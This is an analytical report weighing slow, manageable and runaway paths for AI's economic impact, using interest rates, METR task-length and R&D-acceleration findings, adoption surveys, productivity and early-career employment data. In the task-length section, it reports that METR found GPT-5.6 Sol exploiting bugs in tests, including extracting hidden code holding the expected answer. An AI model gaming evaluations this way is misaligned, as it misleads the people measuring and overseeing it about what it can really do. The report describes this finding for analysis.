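Financial markets could react years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Economists usually write the link as

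r = ρ + γg

In this equation, r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ is how quickly extra income loses value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, 2 percent growth implies an interest rate of 3 percent, and 15 percent growth implies a rate of 16 percent. Fear of extinction should raise rates too, because people who don't expect to survive have less reason to save. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

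Interest rates rise less when investors are unsure whether explosive growth is coming. Suppose they saw a 15 percent chance of ten years of 15 percent growth and otherwise expected 2 percent growth. Average expected growth would be about 4 percent, which suggests an interest rate of 5 percent. But the formula for bond prices gives only 4.2 percent, because a bond's payments are worth little to people who have become rich, so its price mostly reflects the ordinary outcome. A rise from 3 to 4.2 percent could easily have other causes, such as government borrowing. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss it.

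The theory has also drawn objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that growth can take different forms. If it mainly brought new medicines and other new products, people might save more now to afford them. People who fear extinction may also keep saving in case it doesn't happen. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, finds another reason for rates to rise. If AI moves income from workers to the people who control AI systems, and richer households get more of that control, people will compete for wealth in advance. In Maresca's model, this competition raises interest rates substantially before the technology arrives. So the size of a rise in rates can't be converted directly into a growth forecast.

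On the slow path, interest rates should stay close to what they would have been without AI. On the other paths, a shortage of capital pushes them up even if nobody's saving habits change. The net return on capital rises by half a percentage point by 2030 in the substantial scenario and by 1.8 points in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues think both figures could be much higher in a model that linked returns to growth. In a set of slides on monetary policy, Korinek calculates that if machines eventually did all the work, the interest rate would equal output per unit of capital minus depreciation, or about 24 percent with today's capital.

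Share prices are harder to interpret. In the extreme scenario, capital income ends up 81 percent above the no-AI path, but most of the increase comes from new equipment that investors have to pay for. The return on each dollar of existing capital rises by only 28 percent, and higher interest rates reduce what investors will pay for future profits. Competition could also pass most of the gains to customers. On the slow path, shares in AI companies should eventually fall behind the rest of the market, but a bubble could delay that for years.

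Company spending is also evidence of what firms expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. They calculate that the spending would be justified by booms that each multiply the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. Their model implies average growth of 7 percent instead of 2, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. That 5-point increase would put the economy on the runaway path. But firms have overbuilt before, as they did with railways, and an executive who fears losing to a rival may invest without expecting a boom that large.

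### Shenk's three questions

Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) traces this spread to three assumptions and suggests data that could test each one.

One question is whether AI will master work that depends on context and is hard to check. Acemoglu doubts it, while Korinek treats difficulty as a continuous scale along which AI keeps advancing. Shenk would look at pay. If copywriters' wages fell while those of nurses, teachers and tradespeople held up, Acemoglu would be right. If wage gaps between occupations narrowed faster than retraining could explain, AI would be moving into the harder work.

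Tradespeople's wages also hold up in Korinek's extreme scenario, so this test would be more useful if it compared occupations within office work. If pay fell for copywriters but not for managers, whose results are harder to judge, that would support Acemoglu's view.

Forecasters also disagree about how well the economy can absorb AI. In its low estimates, the OECD assumes that regulation, liability and habit will slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects investors to fund whatever is profitable. Shenk's test is whether AI use in regulated, labour-intensive fields such as health care accelerates or levels off. This is a good indicator because the two sides disagree most about these fields, and because regulators publish their approvals.

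The remaining assumption concerns whether AI can automate discovery. Shenk suggests tracking patents per dollar of research, the time from starting research to filing a patent, and the success rate of clinical trials. The decisive sign would be research output that grows with computing power rather than with the number of researchers. Patent measures are easy to game because AI makes applications cheaper to write, whether or not the inventions are any good. Clinical trial results are much harder to fake, but they take years.

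Shenk judged in May 2026 that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics, but warned that forecasts of explosive growth are mostly about later years. The question of automated discovery is less urgent than the other two, because the extreme scenario reaches the runaway path with almost none.

### What to expect on each path

The table gives eleven indicators covering AI's abilities, its use and its effects. Most of the figures come from the three Anthropic scenarios and refer to the start of 2030. Each scenario is only one example of its path, so a reading may well fall between two columns.

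| Indicator | Slow | Manageable | Runaway | How early it moves | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the length of task AI can do to double | Lengthens | Stays about the same | Shortens | Before firms use the new AI | METR; the UK government's AI Security Institute |
| Strength of the software feedback loop | Well below 1 | Below 1 | 1 or more, if a loop drives growth | Before better AI exists | AI companies, which have a stake |
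| Work done with AI at the start of 2028, percent | 2 | 4 | 7 | A year or more before GDP | Census Bureau; university surveys |
| Cost saving per task, percent | 26 | 36 | 55 | Before GDP | Academic field trials |
| Real interest rate, points above the no-AI path | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.8 or much more | Possibly years ahead | Bond markets |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 2 | 14 | 56 | Before productivity | Bureau of Economic Analysis |
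| Office employment, percent change since mid-2026 | −0.5 | −4 | −22 | With output, mostly after 2027 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Office pay relative to other pay, percent change due to AI | −1 | −6 | −34 | Slightly after demand for office workers falls | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Adults with a job, points lost to AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | After office employment falls | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
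| Labour share of income, percent | 59 | 56 | 45 | With output | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| GDP growth in 2029, percent | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 | Last | Bureau of Economic Analysis |

The first two rows are the weakest guides, because similar AI can lead to very different economies. The bottom rows are closest to the definitions of the paths, but they change late. The share of work done with AI and the relative pay of office workers, in the middle rows, offer the best balance between early warning and relevance.

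### Mistakes in reading the evidence

Indicators often move together because they measure nearly the same thing. For example, capital's share of income rises whenever labour's share falls. The Stanford tracker has three measures of software and computing equipment, so a boom in data centres could move several of its ratings at once. Suppose the runaway path starts with a probability of 15 percent, and three indicators each triple its odds. Together they would raise the probability to 83 percent if they were independent, but only to 35 percent if they all reflected a single cause.

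Test scores measure what AI can do, but they are easily mistaken for a measure of how much people use it. If AI could do or help with half of the economy's tasks but people used it for only 5 percent of that work, it would be used in 2.5 percent of all work. That share is lower than in the modest scenario for 2030, even though the AI would be much more capable.

An investment boom can look like higher productivity. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that data centres and related capital accounted for roughly 90 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. A data centre adds to GDP while builders are working on it, even if nobody uses it. An extra $300 billion of domestic construction would raise GDP by about 1 percent in the first year, but spending the same amount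 the next year would add nothing further to growth. The industries that use AI, which Nordhaus examined in his last test, are therefore a better place to look for productivity gains than the industries that build it.

The business cycle causes similar confusion because it can make output grow much faster than employment, as automation can. The Nightly reports that output growth has exceeded employment growth by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. Even if such a gap were certain on the runaway path, the likelihood ratio would therefore be only about 3. Comparing office workers with other workers in the same months removes much of the cycle's effect, though some downturns hit offices particularly hard.

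Taxes can also distort an indicator. Haver Analytics notes that the official labour share counts customs duties as part of income, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If duties rose by 1 percent of total income, the measured labour share would fall by about 0.6 points, as much as AI lowers it by 2030 in the modest scenario.

People also move their thresholds after seeing the results. Once AI has passed a test, a sceptic may decide that the test never mattered, and an enthusiast may keep postponing the date of a predicted boom. This is easier when a measure has several versions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists one recent survey in which generative AI use at work fell and two in which it kept rising towards 50 percent. Someone who chose among them afterwards could support either story. Writing down the survey, the date and the threshold in advance,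 along with whether later revisions will count, avoids this problem.

A fixed threshold can still exaggerate a small change. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab raised its rating of interest rates from neutral to mild evidence between its June and July 2026 updates, but gave the same one-line explanation both times. When a series moves from just below a cut-off to just above it, the odds given to each path should hardly change.

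## Reading AI capability and AI research

By early December 2026, most measures of what AI can do had been rising fast for two years. But these measures mostly count success on tasks that a computer can check, and AI companies supply much of the data on how AI affects their own research.

### Task length

METR times skilled people on a set of programming and research tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent.

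In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 a little over five. The growth rate depends on the starting year:

| Period, up to January 2026 | Doubling time, days | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold |

Part of this acceleration comes from the new tasks. On the old task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year instead of seventeenfold. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend between them steeper. Even on the old set, horizons have grown much faster since 2024 than over the whole period.

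Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is far shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent and about 70 minutes at 80 percent. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours at 50 percent and about 4 hours at 80 percent. If horizons double every four months, the 80 percent horizon of new models would reach today's 50 percent horizon in 8 to 13 months.

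The gap grows quickly at higher standards. METR's curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

With horizons of 16 and 4 hours, *b* is 1, and the chance of success reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR has not tested the curve at that success rate, but an employer who needs nearly perfect work should expect much less from AI than the famous chart suggests.

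Readings above 16 hours are unreliable because METR has few tasks that long. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but only five of its 228 tasks are designed to take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

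Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) found that the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model before it. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored these attempts, and METR considers neither figure reliable.

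In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

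On the slow path, the length of tasks AI can complete should be taking longer to double. The doubling time has instead fallen from about seven months to about four or less, which is evidence for the manageable and runaway paths. But the evidence is much better for programming than for jobs in which people disagree about what counts as good work.

### Breadth

A single benchmark can rank AI models only for a short time, because early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100 percent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. Scores from models that took both an old benchmark and a new one place the two on a common scale.

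Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 points a year since. It finds that the acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Developers train these models largely on problems with checkable answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

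Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best public score has risen by 16 points in 13 months, almost exactly in line with the trend since 2024. Astra scores 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A model with a higher overall score can therefore be worse at some jobs.

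It can also hide whether people find the model useful. In *AI #197*, thezvi judges GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead. OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its developers train it for particular tasks. Perplexity would be harder to inflate by training on test questions, but it is an even less direct measure of the work employers pay for.

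The index and METR's horizons are not independent evidence. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, that implies a doubling every four months, which is the trend METR finds. Both measures are evidence against the slow path, but either one adds very little once the other is taken into account.

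### How much research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Both claims are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

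In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027 and that research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But an index that rises from 1 to 26 percent in six months does not imply that research has become 26 times as fast, or even 26 percent faster.

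Suppose a research project needs 100 days of work that must be done in sequence, and AI takes on 26 of those days. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 74 days, so research would be 1.35 times as fast. If AI did its part three times as fast as people, research would be only 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly, or speed up some of the rest as well.

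METR's Thomas Kwa applies the same reasoning to code. If programming took half of researchers' time and each experiment still needed as much other work as before, faster programming could at most double the number of experiments. If the amount of code more than doubled, that would mean researchers had found a way around the other work, or that much of the extra code contributed little. Kwa notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

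Progress can also stay level because research gets harder. AI companies' research effort was already roughly tripling each year, so a one-time gain of 35 percent equals about three months of ordinary growth. If hiring slowed at the same time, AI could do a quarter of the work without any visible change in the pace of progress.

The index can also understate how much AI speeds up research, because it counts only work that Claude leads. A researcher who writes code with Claude's help may also be working much faster, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from this kind of assistance. Measuring research progress directly is a better way to find out whether AI is speeding it up.

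### Whether research is speeding up

Anthropic has set a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document from September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI, but estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. According to METR's summary of its evaluation (2026), METR had tested the model on five tasks over ten working days, under an agreement that let Anthropic edit the published summary.

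METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much more thorough. Four researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which included scores for three unreleased models.

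The estimate varies a lot with the method. An earlier system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a lower figure because it left out the newest unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports how the result changes with different benchmarks and with other companies' models.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
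|---|---|
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, Anthropic's index with unreleased models | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, just short of a doubling. METR's result is therefore narrowly compatible with the Opus 5.5 system card. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra, who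 works at METR, thinks the November evidence shows that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The cause is harder to establish than the change of pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain it. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Both could be right, because companies also spend on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR also warns that progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

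Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details could help others speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on the company's cooperation. The report still deserves more weight than the employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak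 evidence.

A doubled pace at one leading company counts against the slow path and somewhat in favour of the runaway path. It does not show that the software feedback loop can sustain itself, since METR has measured only one increase in pace. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

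### AI on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimates how often AI agents succeed at work that researchers give them. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the work of writing code for the systems that run finished models.

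Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate AI's abilities. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he finds that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes (their "80 percent horizon"), and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. A projection from the Epoch index to METR's scale gives a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

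Much of the 33-fold gap may come from the people used for comparison. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about threefold. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

The slow growth looks different at a lower standard of reliability. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates gives these rough horizons:

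| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 percent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. A curve drawn through two points is crude, but its October figure matches Naam's. This suggests that agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. Such agents suit a laboratory researcher who can try them and discard bad results better than an employer who wants to stop checking the work.

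Open-ended research is harder still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This evidence is limited, because it covers only two cases and the model is no longer the best, but it agrees with METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests were useful.

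These results favour the manageable path over the runaway one, because they suggest that people still have to choose the questions and catch the mistakes. They are also compatible with the slow path if checking takes most of the time AI saves. OpenAI also reports more research activity, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

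### Cost

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes. The price per token for a given level of ability tends to fall quickly as algorithms and chips improve. An employer, however, pays for finished work:

cost per completed task = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens at $20 per million, which costs $2, and someone spends $10 worth of time checking the result. Half the attempts succeed, so each completed task costs $24. A year later, the price per token has fallen by 90 percent, but a new agent uses 2 million tokens because it reasons for longer and tests its own work. An attempt now costs $4 in tokens and $10 in checking, and 60 percent succeed. Each completed task costs about $23, only 3 percent less than before, despite the 90 percent fall in the token price.

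The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and AI achieve the same improvement. AI is better value below that budget, and people are better value above it. METR tested the metric on a real research problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour.

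Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, increased training speed by about 1.5 percent. If it used its whole budget, each 1 percent gain cost about $6,700, more than twice the human figure. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so AI was cheaper than humans only for small improvements, if at all. The contest was a demanding test because volunteers had already made training 33 times as fast. METR also stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

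OpenAI's researchers evidently think AI is worth a lot of money. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September and twice the pay for an eight-hour day at the wage METR assumes. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher said 30 percent of their team's computing power. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price, and few employers could justify spending that much. On present evidence, high costs make the slow path more likely for difficult, open-ended work. They are weaker evidence about routine office tasks, where an attempt is cheap and a mistake is easy to spot.

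### What capability can separate

Rapid progress is possible on all three paths but less likely on the slow one, because that path includes cases where AI stops improving. Suppose the readings on task length and breadth are twice as probable on the manageable and runaway paths as on the slow one. This ratio is a judgment, not a measurement. Probabilities of 40, 45 and 15 percent for the slow, manageable and runaway paths then become 25, 56 and 19 percent. The slow path loses more than a third of its probability, but the manageable path remains three times as likely as the runaway path.

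METR's findings at Anthropic could shift those odds a little. If a doubled pace of research is 1.5 times as probable on the runaway path as on either of the other two, the three probabilities become 23, 51 and 26 percent. A larger ratio would be hard to defend, because the economy could reach the runaway path with almost no help from faster research.

The evidence of runaway AI progress would be much stronger if results from released models confirmed a second doubling on the same index and agents succeeded at 80 percent of day-long tasks. Even then, whether the economy was on the manageable or the runaway path would depend on how quickly firms used that AI and whether the workers it displaced found other jobs.

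## Reading the economy

By early December 2026, AI showed up clearly in American investment figures but was hard to find in those for productivity and jobs. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) call this a buildout phase, in which firms are still installing a technology that has yet to change the wider economy. All three paths could begin that way, so it helps to compare each figure with what the Anthropic scenarios imply for late 2026 and 2027.

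### How much firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau publishes the share of firms that have recently used AI. That share rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. Earlier figures aren't comparable, because the bureau changed its method in late 2025, as Gowder notes in a summary of Federal Reserve research.

Just before that change, adoption seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the older Census data that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent. In another survey, 12.1 percent of adults used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6 percent did a year later. The growth since November 2025 suggests that the stall was brief, or that the older question missed some of the increase.

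The share of firms that use AI is much higher than the share of work done with it, because most of these firms use it lightly. The survey of executives that Klement described found average use of an hour and a half a week, which is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 28 percent of the executives never used AI themselves, and Klement reports that only 7 percent of respondents used it for more than five hours a week.

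Surveys of committed users show the same gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners. In that survey, 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

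Growth in AI use is a better guide than its level to which scenario is unfolding. From mid-2026 to the start of 2028, the share of work done with AI grows by about 35 percent a year in the modest scenario, doubles every year in the substantial one and triples every year in the extreme one. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent, equivalent to 35 percent a year, which matches the modest scenario. Executives' average time using AI grew faster, rising by about half in a little under a year, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. That rate falls between the modest and substantial scenarios.

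Neither measure comes close to tripling. This is evidence against the runaway path, but weak evidence, because both measures mostly describe the months before the scenarios separate. Hours may also become a worse measure as agents improve, since someone who spends ten minutes handing an agent a day's work is counted as using AI for only ten minutes.

### From faster work to more output

Even heavy use of AI can produce little extra output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

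The first gap, between code and releases, is about the size one would expect if AI sped up only the coding. Suppose coding takes 36 percent of the time needed for a release, and design, review and testing take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 77 percent as long as before (0.64 + 0.36/2.8), so a team can finish 1.3 times as many. The real split may be different. Some of the extra code probably went into larger releases, and some was probably no good.

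The second gap is between releases and value. If 30 percent more apps compete for the same users, most of the extra work may go unnoticed. More activity in a code repository doesn't necessarily mean more economic output, which rises only if customers get something they value more or the firm makes the same product with fewer hours.

Rinehart (2026) testified to the Senate that the quality of work can also stagnate or worsen when people use AI for tasks beyond its abilities, rely on it too much or try to do too many things at once. Someone then has to fix the mistakes, and an experiment that times only the first draft leaves out that work.

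*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap in a survey of American executives, who perceive larger gains than their firms' measurements show. The gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This is mildly good news for workers, because a firm that uses AI to win customers has less reason to cut staff. The finding also supports the objection that Acemoglu's formula is too narrow.

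### Productivity

Official figures show a clear improvement in American productivity, but most of it came too early for AI to be the main cause. The table gives growth in output per hour for businesses outside farming. The 2023 figure comes from CME Group, those for 2024 and 2025 from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), and the latest from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

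| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |

Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But growth was fastest in 2024, when people used generative AI for at most a few percent of their working hours, and it has slowed since then even as AI use has spread.

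*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. Possible factors include the wave of new businesses that began during the pandemic and the tight labour market that followed, which helped people move to better jobs. The International Monetary Fund is more open to AI as a cause. It thinks the pickup "may in part reflect" early effects of AI, according to *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (Gulf News, 2026).

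By a rough calculation, AI could account for about a tenth of the improvement. An extra 0.7 percentage points a year since late 2019 adds up to nearly 5 percent more output per hour. The simple rule put AI's effect on TFP at 0.3 percent by mid-2026, which would raise output per hour by about 0.5 percent once investment had caught up. Even if people used AI for twice as much work as the rule assumes, most of the improvement would have other causes.

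TFP itself has probably grown more slowly than output per hour, because firms have been buying so much equipment.

The best evidence for an AI effect comes from particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But this sector sells AI as well as using it, so booming sales can look like more efficient work.

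Soto and colleagues compare industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, with less exposed ones, such as construction. Productivity appears to grow faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in both groups have been fairly consistent over time. A widening gap would be much better evidence of an effect from AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds that AI raises productivity, but the result becomes less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

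Productivity growth in the latest quarter is less impressive than it looks. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with hours worked almost flat. The government later raised its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), so the productivity figure will probably rise too. But productivity also grew at a rate of 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and growth over the following year was only 2.1 percent.

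GDP doesn't separate the paths yet. Forecasters expect US growth of 2.6 percent for 2026, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026), which is well within the normal variation for all three paths. Weak measured productivity is only slight evidence for the slow path, because it could be the bottom of a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises.

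### Young workers and exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an AI effect on employment is among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first published in 2025, follows millions of workers through the records of ADP, a large payroll company. The August 2026 update finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 percent below that of their peers, but it does not find widespread displacement.

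The cause is disputed. The study accounts for shocks that affect a whole firm, so bad years at some technology companies can't by themselves explain its findings. But interest rates rose sharply in 2022, as the pandemic hiring boom was ending and shortly before ChatGPT appeared. A firm that hired too many programmers in 2021 might stop recruiting junior ones while keeping its accountants and sales staff, which could look like an effect of AI in the data. Eckhardt and Goldschlag observe that people blame AI for both the cooling market for technology workers and rising unemployment among recent graduates, but neither trend establishes the cause.

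The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper finds the opposite pattern across industries, where AI is associated with a shift towards younger and relatively less educated workers. Payroll records deserve more weight because they follow individuals, but the conflict is a reason not to treat 19 percent as AI's effect. Soto and colleagues cite other early evidence that AI reduces the hiring of young workers rather than causing layoffs. Carollo and colleagues also think AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations.

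If AI caused the whole 19 percent shortfall, the effect is serious for these workers but small for the country. Suppose 3 million Americans of that age would otherwise have held highly exposed jobs. The shortfall would then be 570,000 jobs, or about 0.2 percent of adults, even if none of the people affected found other work. That is below the 0.5 percent line between the slow and manageable paths, but a shortfall that spread to workers in their thirties could cross it.

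Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found only small effects, which is reassuring mainly about people who already have jobs. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time on average, and the study ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1 percent. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before capable agents were available, and a survey of workers can easily miss graduates who couldn't get hired.

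Employers report little change in employment from AI so far. More than 90 percent of the executives in the international survey said AI had not affected employment at their firms from 2023 to 2025. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 6 percent of the owners who used AI had cut staff because of it and 5 percent had added staff.

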